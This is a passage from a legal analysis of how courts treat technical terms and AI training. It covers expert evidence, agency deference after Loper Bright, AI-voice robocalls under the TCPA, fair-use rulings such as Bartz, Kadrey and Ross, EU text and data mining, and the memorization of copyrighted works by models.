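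English courts draw the same line between fact and law but manage experts differently. An expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party paying the fee. The judge can order the two sides' experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. If one expert uses "memorized" for any text a model can complete and the other uses it only for long word-for-word passages, the joint statement should show this difference before the trial. The ban on expert evidence about law does not cover foreign law, which English courts treat as a fact, so an American lawyer can testify in London about what the US Copyright Act means.

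In Germany the court normally chooses the expert and decides what to ask. A report that one side commissions counts as part of that side's argument. An expert whom the court appoints works for neither side, but the court's question can contain the disputed word. If the court asks whether a model "memorized" a song, the expert will probably answer in the same terms. A German court can also decide that it needs no expert, as the Munich court did in GEMA's case.

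### A technical meaning as a fact

*Teva* concerned a patent on a method of making Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis. The active ingredient is a mixture of molecules of different sizes, and the patent gave it "a molecular weight of 5 to 9 kilodaltons" without explaining how to calculate it. Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the patent was too indefinite to be valid because "molecular weight" could mean three different things.

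Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, illustrated them with ten molecules, of which four weigh 6 kilodaltons, three weigh 8 and three weigh 9. The "peak average" is the most common weight, 6. The "number average" is the total weight divided by the number of molecules, 75 / 10 = 7.5. The "weight average" counts heavier molecules for more. Breyer put it at more than 8, but the formula chemists normally use gives

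(4 × 6² + 3 × 8² + 3 × 9²) / 75 = 7.72

The slip made no difference to the case, but a chemist would have caught it.

The trial judge heard experts and found that a skilled reader would take molecular weight in the patent to mean the peak average. A graph in the patent seemed to contradict this, because its legend gave one sample's molecular weight as 7.7 while the curve peaked at about 6.8. Teva's expert testified that converting laboratory data into such a curve shifts the peak slightly, and Sandoz's expert disagreed. The judge believed Teva's expert, but the Federal Circuit rejected the explanation and held the patent invalid.

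The Supreme Court vacated that ruling by seven votes to two. An appeals court must accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous, including findings about how specialists understand a term or a graph. It decides afresh what the patent means in light of those findings, because that is a question of law. Deference may not change the result. When the case came back, the Federal Circuit accepted the finding about the curve and still held the patent indefinite.

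If courts treated statutes as they treat patents under *Teva*, an appeals court would have to defer to a trial judge's finding about what programmers meant by "instructions" in 1980. Neither the majority nor the dissent in *Teva* proposed this rule. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that statutes usually address the general public and rest on general facts that people debate before Congress votes, whereas a patent rests on narrow technical facts that few people consider. Justice Thomas, dissenting, replied that courts already treat the technical meaning of a statutory word as a question of law, and that they should treat patents the same way because patents also bind the public.

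Breyer's distinction between statutes and patent claims is weak for a statute that regulates a trade. The telephone companies' "charges" and "classifications" in *Louisiana Public Service Commission* were about as specialized as the terms in a patent claim, and Breyer acknowledged that the differences hold "typically (though not always)".

A better reason not to extend *Teva* is that a statute should mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose authors sue two AI companies in different courts. One judge believes an expert who says engineers once used a word broadly, and the other believes an expert who says they used it narrowly. If the appeals courts had to accept both findings, the companies would owe different duties under the same statute because different experts testified.

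A lawyer should still prove trade usage at trial, since an appeals court will normally work from the trial record. Manuals and textbooks from the period are better evidence than an expert's memory, and an appeals judge can read them just as well as a trial judge can.

### What courts owe to agencies

Agencies that enforce a statute often publish their own reading of it. For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine required American federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding, courts must now use their own judgment and may not defer to an agency simply because a statute is ambiguous.

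An agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 case the Court quoted, the reading's weight depends on how thorough the agency was, how good its reasons are and whether it has been consistent. A reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was enacted and has kept to it, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress can also give an agency the power to define a term, and courts then check that the agency stayed within that power.

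Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that "Congress expects courts to handle technical statutory questions", with help from the parties and from outsiders who file briefs. He was answering the argument by *Chevron*'s defenders that agencies understand technical statutes better than judges do.

After *Loper Bright*, some agency orders still seemed to bind trial judges. The Hobbs Act gives people 60 days to challenge certain orders in an appeals court, and some courts treated an order that survived this period as binding in later lawsuits. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a chiropractic practice sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 over advertisements McKesson had faxed without consent. Public Citizen's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp* explains that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had read the Act to cover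 traditional fax machines but not online fax services. The trial judge therefore limited the class action to people with traditional machines. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial judges must interpret such a statute independently while giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect".

The US Copyright Office's report on AI training can likewise persuade a court but not bind it. British judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

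### AI voices under a 1991 statute

The 1991 Act also restricts calls to homes "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message", as quoted in *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling Prohibiting the Use of AI-Generated Voice in Robocalls* (Bagg, Fowler and Kim, 2024). Callers generally need consent for these calls. In early 2024, voters in the New Hampshire presidential primary received robocalls in an AI-generated voice that sounded like President Biden's. On February 8, the FCC ruled that the restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices", according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

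Since *McLaughlin*, a judge in a robocall suit has to check this reading instead of just applying it. The reading is sound for a voice that software produces entirely. The Act does not define "artificial" and it binds everyone, so the word has its ordinary meaning, made by people rather than occurring naturally. Companies already sold speech synthesizers in 1991, so computed voices were not new, though AI has made them far more convincing. The Act's use of "prerecorded" alongside "artificial" supports the same reading, because "artificial" would add nothing if it covered only recordings.

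The FCC's reasons add little to this. ABA Banking Journal's *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024) reports the FCC's reasoning that voice cloning "artificially simulates" a human voice, which assumes that a cloned voice is artificial. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) notes that a week earlier the agency's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, had announced a proposal to "make AI voice-generated robocalls illegal". A defendant could argue that this implies the calls were not already illegal, much as the majority in *News Corp* relied on the British government's decision to "extend" a tax exemption. The ruling also came 33 years after the Act, so it is poor evidence of what people understood in 1991. These weaknesses matter little, because the Act's text supports the FCC's conclusion on its own.

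The FCC had read the same Act to exclude online faxes, a newer technology. The two rulings are consistent because the Act defines a fax machine as equipment that turns paper documents into signals or signals into paper documents, but places no such limit on "artificial".

The restrictions are harder to apply to live calls. Inside Global Tech reports that they apply even if a live agent is on the call, controlling the voice so that the agent seems to be speaking. That fits the statute's text when the agent picks sentences and software speaks them, because the restriction depends on the voice, not on who chose the words. But some call centers use software that changes a live speaker's accent, and it is unclear whether the listener hears an artificial voice or a real one with some processing. Ordinary mobile phones also process speech, sending a compact description of the sound from which the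 receiving phone rebuilds the voice. If every computer-generated voice were artificial, nearly every mobile call would use an artificial voice.

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the judge has to decide which systems produce an "artificial" voice. An expert could explain how much of a speaker's own voice each system preserves, and courts may still credit the FCC's knowledge of telephone technology after *Loper Bright*. The Act allows damages of $500 for each call, so a lot of money can depend on the decision.

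### Other ways technical words reach judges

Judges also pick up technical vocabulary from background reading. The Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, sends them printed copies of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025). This edition is the first with a chapter on AI, written by Baker and Hobart. The chapter is mostly about whether to admit AI outputs as evidence, but lawyers can quote its descriptions in a dispute about a statute.

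Those descriptions do not all favor one side. Baker and Hobart write that AI is not "learning" as humans do, but a few paragraphs later, using the word in a different sense, they say that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, was learning. They also quote IBM's online statement that generative models "compress a dataset into a dense representation". A copyright owner would like that phrase, since a compressed recording of a song is still a copy of the song, but it does not establish that anyone can recover a particular work from a model.

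*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023) contains mistakes. Its glossary describes a system that "gradually tweaks its code" as it learns, but training changes a model's parameters and normally leaves the code alone. This could mislead a judge deciding whether a model is a "program". The guide also describes AlphaGo as improving without training data, although the 2016 version had trained on millions of positions from human games. The glossary has no separate entry for "model", "training" or "memorization". Baker and Hobart warn that the field will have moved on before the guide is in print and that a case may need its own expert. Lawyers should still read the guide because the judge may have read it.

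Some judges hold a tutorial where each side explains the technology before legal argument begins. In English patent cases, the parties often agree on a written primer. Both save time, but an undisputed background sentence such as "the model learns from books" can later look like a concession. The parties can prevent this by stating in the primer that its vocabulary is not an admission about what any statute means.

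### Writing the expert's report

A useful report describes what the machine does and leaves the disputed word to the lawyers and the judge. An expert, or a lawyer reviewing a draft, can check the following:

1. List the disputed statutory words and their relatives, such as "artificial" and "artificially", and keep them out of the description.
2. Identify what you tested: the model file or the whole product, which version, and with what settings and filters.
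3. Describe the input, each operation and the output. Prefer verbs like "calculates" and "sends" to verbs like "knows" and "understands".
4. If you need a trade word such as "memorized", define it, and mention any competing definition that would change your result.
5. Report the number of attempts, the failures and a comparison that shows how often the result would occur anyway.
6. Put evidence of how the trade used a word in a separate part of the report, with documents from the year of the statute.

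The table applies this to two sentences, with invented facts.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The defendant calls people with an artificial voice. | The agent clicks on a sentence, and software computes the sound of it from a 30-second recording of another person. The listener never hears the agent's own voice. |
| The model memorized the novel. | We typed in the first 50 tokens of 100 passages from the novel. The model continued 62 of them word for word for at least 50 more tokens. It did this for none of 100 passages from a similar novel that came out after its training ended. |

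The revised sentences are less forceful, and a client may prefer the originals. But the other side can repeat the test on the novel and will have trouble getting either description excluded as an opinion about the law.

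## Training and learning in copyright law

No rule in the US Copyright Act depends on whether a machine learned. Section 106 gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work in copies, and section 107 makes an exception for fair use. Neither section contains the words "train" or "learn". Congress called its first copyright statute, in 1790, an act "for the encouragement of learning", but it meant learning by human readers.

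Training a language model involves copying from the start, because a company downloads or scans the texts, stores them and feeds them through the model. Even the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief supporting OpenAI in a group of copyright suits in New York, describes training as making copies of works and converting them into numbers. AI companies therefore seldom deny that they made copies, and argue instead that the copying was fair.

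Section 107 lists some purposes for which a use can be fair, including criticism, research and teaching. Engineers sometimes say that they "teach" a model, but the statute follows "teaching" with "including multiple copies for classroom use", so the word plainly refers to teaching pupils. The listed purposes are only examples, and a company's use can be fair without matching any of them.

### The four factors

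A court deciding whether a use is fair weighs four factors together:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the defendant used
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Congress deliberately left these factors flexible. A House report on the 1976 Act, which the Justice Department quotes, states that Congress did not intend "to freeze the doctrine in the statute" during a period of rapid technological change. Judges therefore ask what a new use resembles and don't have to decide whether an old word covers a new machine, as they had to with piano rolls. AI companies argue that training a model resembles learning.

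Under the first factor, courts favor a "transformative" use, meaning one that has a further purpose or different character and does not simply replace the original. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan entire books to build a search engine that showed short snippets. Finding out which books contain a word is a different purpose from reading them. AI companies similarly argue that they copy novels so that a model can learn patterns of language, not so that anyone can read the novels.

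The comparison with learning also matters under the fourth factor, where the relevant harm is substitution, in which people get the copy or something like it instead of the original. If a model is like a student, the books people later write with it are ordinary competition, which every author faces from other well-read authors. A court that instead sees the model as a product made from the books it was trained on may be more willing to count the sales those books lose to it.

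The other two fair use factors have mattered less. The second, the nature of the work, gives creative works more protection than factual ones. Under the third, the amount copied, courts look mainly at how much of a book reaches the public, although copying the whole book may seem to weigh against the company.

### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco ruled on the comparison within two days of each other in June 2025.

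In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a central library and trained its models on selections from that library.

Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it transformative, "spectacularly so". He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer. People may have to pay to get a book, he reasoned, but charging them each time they draw on it to write something new would be "unthinkable". The plaintiffs also feared a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works.

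Alsup could have reached the same result on the first fair use factor without the comparison to schoolchildren. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and *Authors Guild* already allowed copying whole works for a different purpose. On the fourth factor, the comparison was his main reason for disregarding the competing books.

The comparison did not help Anthropic with the pirated copies. Alsup held that the company had no right to build a permanent library out of them, even if it also used some for training. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 a book.

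In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. One was Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, the novel that Llama imitated without closely reproducing it in the experiment described earlier. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he called the comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy" because teaching a child to write does not create a product that lets one person generate countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. He called the harm from such competition "market dilution" and expected that AI companies would generally have to pay for the works they train on because of it.

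Meta still won, because the authors had barely raised dilution and had no evidence of it. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their books and that they had lost the fees Meta might have paid for permission to train. Tests designed to make Llama reproduce the books got no more than 50 words from any of them. Chhabria rejected the lost-fees argument as circular, since Meta would owe a fee only if the training was not already fair use. He added that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

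Chhabria also explained, under the first fair use factor, that a model trained by billions of small corrections does not take in a book the way a person does. This difference helps an AI company, because a use that resembled reading would have the same purpose as the original book. A company that compares training to reading under the fourth factor can therefore weaken its own case on the first.

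The table shows which side each factor favored on the training claim in these two cases and in the 2025 trial court ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which is discussed next.

| Factor | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | authors | authors | Ross |
| Amount used | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
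| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |

Chhabria has the stronger argument about schoolchildren, because the fourth fair use factor concerns the "effect" of a use, and two learners can work in the same way but affect a market very differently. His own theory of market dilution has a weakness, though, because copyright does not normally protect a novelist from new novels that copy nothing. He acknowledged that this kind of dilution had never decided a case before.

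### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Court opinions are free to copy. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, add headnotes to them, which are short summaries of each point of law. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut down its service the next year, citing the cost of the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

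In the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves describes what Ross copied. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the contractor labeled as "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" answers. The drafters based the questions on thousands of headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote. Ross then trained its program on the memos to recognize which passages answer which questions.

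An expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions, although the questions differed from the wording of the opinions. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, compared the texts one by one. He found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes.

In 2023 Bibas left fair use to a jury, reasoning that the copying could be transformative if the program had only studied patterns of language in the headnotes. Fair use therefore depended largely on what the program had learned. In February 2025 he reconsidered and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes this as the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. This time Bibas considered Ross's purpose in using the headnotes, which was to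 build a competing research tool more easily. He also found that the copying could harm the market for legal research and a potential market for training data.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026. The court accepted the engineers' vocabulary, but this did not help Ross. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's program "had to learn" what makes an opinion responsive to a question, and a footnote explains machine learning in similar terms. Yet the court, as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial ...* (2026), treated training as an "intermediate step" toward a service with much the same purpose as Westlaw, which made the use "minimally transformative at best". Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

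In April 2026, the same court ruled in a case about UpCodes, an online service that had republished technical standards governments had made part of their building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the court thought this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes copied word for word, because its purpose was to tell people what the law is. The owner of the standards had also failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. UpCodes, which trained no model and published exact copies, therefore did better than Ross, which trained a model and never showed users the headnotes.

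### How far *Ross* reaches

Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that Ross's program was not generative AI, because it returned passages from existing opinions and created no new expression. Bibas had drawn the same distinction. The copyright scholar Sag (2025) found it unclear in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, a comment on the 2025 ruling. Sag also criticized Bibas for not engaging with earlier cases that allowed copying for analysis, such as those on plagiarism detection and the scanning of libraries.

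It is hard to predict which side the distinction will help. A chatbot that drafts emails and translates menus serves purposes remote from a novel's, which favors its maker on the first factor. But unlike Ross's search engine, which could not write a competing headnote, a chatbot can also write a competing novel. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the argument that the headnotes show relatively little creativity, so novelists would start from a stronger position on the second factor.

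Commentators read the ruling according to their interests. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that favors wide access to knowledge, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. Courts in New York and California, where most of the large suits are, do not have to follow the ruling.

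Its treatment of training as a step toward something else is the point most easily applied elsewhere. If a court judges training by the finished product, a company that trains a model to write news summaries for news readers is in a worse position than one whose model has thousands of unrelated uses.

### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department

Two parts of the federal government have given courts opposite advice about learning.

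The Copyright Office addressed the comparison between training and human learning in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. It accepted that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but rejected the argument that training must be fair because people learn from books too. The Office reasoned that a student may not copy a whole library to study it. It added that people remember what they read imperfectly, while a company makes exact copies and gets a model that can produce work at superhuman speed. The Office also thought that market dilution could count as harm, as Judge Chhabria did a month later.

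The Justice Department took the other side on September 1, 2026. It described the copies as "learning material" and asked the New York court to treat training and output as separate uses. It argued that training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace anyone's book or article. If a chatbot prints a newspaper article, the department argued, a court can deal with that output separately. It also argued that new works that do not resemble the originals do no harm that copyright law recognizes, however many there are.

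The Department cites Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that under Chhabria's reasoning, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for everything she later published. This argument overlooks Chhabria's concern with scale. Under his reasoning, market dilution is a reason to doubt that the original copying was fair use, and one teenager learning to write this way had no measurable effect on the market for Hemingway's work.

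The Department also separates the uses unevenly. When it analyzes training, it excludes the harm that outputs may do but counts their benefits, such as edited emails and help with scientific research, in training's favor. If those benefits are relevant to why a company trains a model, it is difficult to see why competing outputs are not. The Department has a stronger argument that competition from works that copy nothing is usually lawful, because that objection holds whether or not a court separates the uses.

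The Department cites *Loper Bright* to argue that the Office's view deserves no deference, but its own brief deserves none either, and the Office at least has long experience of copyright law. The brief openly rests in part on national security and the wish to lead the world in AI. Those aims explain the government's interest more than they support a reading of section 107. Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to the brief, and Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters denied that it helped Ross. The court ruled against Ross four weeks after the Department filed the brief.

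### Whether training is learning

*Fair Learning* (2021), by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, is the best-known scholarly case for comparing training to learning. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas or the way a language works. Lemley and Casey argue that copying a work only to get at these unprotected parts should usually be fair use, because otherwise the copyright owner would control things that copyright leaves free to everyone. They consider the fair use claim weaker when a company copies to capture expression, for example by training a model on one songwriter's work to produce similar songs.

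Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025) that AI companies want well-written books for their expression, the way their authors wrote them, and that a list of the facts in a novel would be of little use for training.

Both positions depend partly on what a particular model retains of a particular book. Lemley and Casey's argument fits a model that keeps only general patterns of English from a novel much better than one that can also recite the novel.

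The comparison also assumes that people may copy freely to learn, which American courts have not held. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a scientist at the oil company photocopied eight journal articles to keep for research. Although the scientist was learning, the federal appeals court in New York held that the copying was not fair use, partly because Texaco could have bought a license. Reading the journals did not infringe, because a reader makes no copy, but a company that trains a model does. Learning can be a purpose that a court should take seriously under the first fair use factor, but it does not excuse the copying that made it possible.

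### Text and data mining in the European Union

EU law has a list of specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defense. The exception that matters most for training covers text and data mining. It comes from a 2019 directive, which each member state had to write into its own law. The directive defines the activity it permits, so the description of what happens in training bears much more directly on the legal question here. Szpunar (2026) sets out the definition in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, and the table breaks it down phrase by phrase.

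| Words of the definition | Does training fit? |
|---|---|
| "any automated analytical technique" | "Any" is broad, and a program does the training. An opponent can say that training builds a product and that the analysis is incidental. |
| "aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" | Training compares predictions with digital text. A company that starts with printed books has to scan them first, and needs the exception to cover that copy too. |
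| "in order to generate information" | Parameters record relationships that the program found in the text. An opponent can say that "information" means findings that people can read and use. |
| "includes but is not limited to" | The kinds of information listed next are only examples. |
| "patterns, trends and correlations" | This is close to how engineers describe what a model learns. A memorized poem is hard to call a pattern. |

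The text favors the AI companies on the whole. Nothing in it requires a person to read the results, and the taxi model's 2.99 is information about how fares relate to distance. The best objection concerns purpose, because legislators in 2019 were thinking of researchers who search thousands of papers for a link between a gene and a disease, and may not have imagined a model that writes papers. But under the approach Lord Leggatt took to newspapers, that would not count against the AI companies.

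The AI Act of 2024 also suggests that the exception in the 2019 directive covers training. It requires providers of general-purpose models to respect the opt-outs that the directive allows, which would make little sense if the exception had nothing to do with training. But the Act did not amend the directive's definition, and what legislators assumed in 2024 is only indirect evidence of what the 2019 text means.

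To rely on the exception, the company must have lawful access to the work, which should rule out pirate libraries, and it may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Rightsholders can also opt out, except when a research organization does the mining. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that had compiled a public dataset of nearly six billion links to images with their descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs so that software could check whether it matched its description. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that this was text and data mining, because the software compared the picture with its description to look for a correlation, and it dismissed the claim under the exception for scientific research. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and also applied the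 general exception. The picture agency's website had prohibited automated downloading in ordinary English, but the appeal court found that this was not a machine-readable opt-out in 2021.

The LAION decision is good authority on preparing a dataset, but the copying at issue did not include training a model on the photograph. Comparing pictures with captions also fits the word "correlations" in the legal definition of data mining more neatly than training a chatbot does. In GEMA's case, the Munich court held that memorizing lyrics in a model goes beyond data mining.

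### The opinion in *Like Company v Google*

The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had summarized its articles, and a court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered an opinion on November 3, 2026. The Court often follows such opinions but is not bound by them.

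Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training. He considers them hypothetical because nothing in the case supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is the use covered by press publishers' special right. He discusses the questions anyway to assist the Court, but warns that he will sometimes express "a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases.

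In his view, training on protected works involves reproducing them, even if the process is called "learning". This agrees with the American starting point. He considers the trained model separately from the copies made before and during training. Even if the exception covers those copies, a court may still have to decide what the finished model file contains.

Szpunar examines the exception's text, context and purpose, then applies the three-step test, a rule in international copyright treaties and EU law that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He finds neither conflict nor unreasonable harm, and concludes that the test does not require a different interpretation. He would hardly need those findings if training fell outside the exception, so he evidently reads data mining as including training. His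 finding on harm puts him at odds with the Copyright Office and Chhabria, who both took seriously the harm that large numbers of machine-made works could do.

He also asks whether EU copyright law applies to training outside the EU. Many large models come from American companies, so the answer could matter more in practice than the definition of data mining. Getty Images dropped its claim about training in England because of the same territorial problem.

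Szpunar gives firmer advice on chatbots that answer questions about the news. Gemini can search the web, retrieve an article and base its answer on the text, even if the model has learned nothing from that article. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. He considers it an online use of the article that may involve copies requiring the publisher's permission, depending on the circumstances.

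The Court has not yet ruled. If it accepts that the training questions are hypothetical, it may not answer them, and courts in Hamburg, Munich and elsewhere would have to keep applying the definition without its guidance.

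## Memorization and the trained model in copyright law

Even if a company may lawfully copy songs to train a model, the finished model may itself be a copy of them. A company that distributes such a model needs permission or a defense in every country where people download it, even if the training took place elsewhere. Courts in London and Munich ruled on this question a week apart in November 2025. The London judge held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The Munich court held that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies of nine song lyrics. The claimants had argued and proved very different things, so the rulings are less contradictory than they look.

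### Three definitions of a copy

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Copyright Act of 1976 | Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 | Copyright directive of 2001 |
| What counts | a "material object" in which a work is "fixed" | an "infringing copy" is an "article" whose making infringed, or would have infringed in the UK; copying means reproducing a work "in any material form" | reproduction "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part |
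| How long it must last | more than a "transitory duration" | even "transient" copies count | "temporary or permanent" |
| How people perceive the work | directly or "with the aid of a machine or device" | not stated | not stated |

In American law, the material object would be the disk or chip that holds the model file. Nobody can read a lyric in the parameters, but the statute doesn't require this because it allows a work to be perceived "with the aid of a machine or device", wording that superseded the piano-roll ruling in *White-Smith*.

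*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) is the leading case on how long a copy must last. The cable company Cablevision planned to let customers record programs on its servers. Its system passed every channel through a buffer that held at most 1.2 seconds of programming before overwriting it. The federal appeals court in New York read "fixed" to require both that a medium embody the work and that it do so for more than a transitory duration. The buffer failed the second requirement. A model file can sit on a disk for years, which meets the duration requirement, so the dispute is about whether the file embodies the work.

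The European text is the broadest. German courts ask whether something physically fixes a work so that people can perceive it, directly or indirectly, according to the Munich court's judgment against OpenAI, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). The British text is the hardest for a claimant to use against someone who trained a model abroad, because the model must be both an "article" and an "infringing copy". But a model that recites a whole song on request could plausibly meet any of the three definitions.

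### How often a memorized text comes out

A language model produces a passage one token at a time, so the chance of getting the whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, a passage of 50 tokens comes out word for word about 60 percent of the time:

0.99^50 = 0.605

At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about half a percent:

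0.9^50 = 0.005

Even if a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to every token in the passage, a tester would have to prompt the model about 200 times, on average, to see the passage once.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and several co-authors multiplied token probabilities to measure memorization. When anyone can download a model's parameters, researchers can calculate these probabilities without waiting for the text to appear. The team cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first 50, and computed the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, that chance was at least one in two for passages covering 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, but for passages covering well under 1 percent of *Sandman Slim*. This is a strict test, because a one-in-two chance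 requires an average probability of nearly 0.99 per token.

Makers of commercial chatbots do not release the models' parameters, so researchers have to rely on outputs. The study of four commercial systems described earlier recovered, nearly word for word, 95.8 percent of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. All four models date from 2025, so the results do not describe today's products.

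The number of attempts matters when a claimant offers outputs as evidence. *GEMA v Suno*, a later Munich case about AI-generated music, involved 176 identical prompts. If a passage has the half-percent chance calculated above, the chance of seeing it at least once in 176 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.00515)^176 = 0.60

That is the same as the chance of seeing the 0.99 passage on the first attempt. We can therefore infer little from one success in 176 attempts about how easily an ordinary user would get the text. The success is still strong evidence that the model has memorized the passage. Even if a model that had never seen the passage gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, which is generous, it would produce all 50 tokens only about once in 10^15 attempts. These figures only illustrate the reasoning, because courts in a music case compare melodies, not tokens.

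AI companies also argue that a model is too small to contain its training data. In *Getty*, the High Court of Justice accepted a calculation by an expert, Professor Brox, who compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with a model file of 3.44 gigabytes, which is about 64,000 times smaller. But the dataset's nearly six billion images average about 38 kilobytes each, so the model file has room for some 90,000 of them, if it holds nothing else.

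The estimate by Morris and colleagues of 3.6 bits per parameter supports the same conclusion for text. It is uncertain whether the estimate holds for larger models, but if it does, a model with 70 billion parameters could retain 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, perhaps 60 terabytes of text, so the 70-billion-parameter version could hold roughly one part in 2,000 of it. That is still far more than the first Harry Potter book, which takes up less than half a megabyte. The size argument defeats a claim that a model stores all its training text, but a copyright owner only needs to show that it stores one work.

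### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. It dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. That left secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an infringing copy.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith took the technical facts from the experts' reports, their joint statement and a primer that both sides had agreed on. The primer described memorization as the use of some of a network's weights to represent individual training images instead of general patterns, usually because the training data contained duplicates. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to ones it was trained on. But Getty Images offered no evidence that the model had memorized any of its photographs, and accepted that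 the weights contained no copies of them.

Getty Images relied instead on the word "making". Stability had copied the photographs into cloud storage and into the memory of the processors that trained the model. Getty argued that making the model this way in the UK would have infringed its copyright, and that this was all the Act required.

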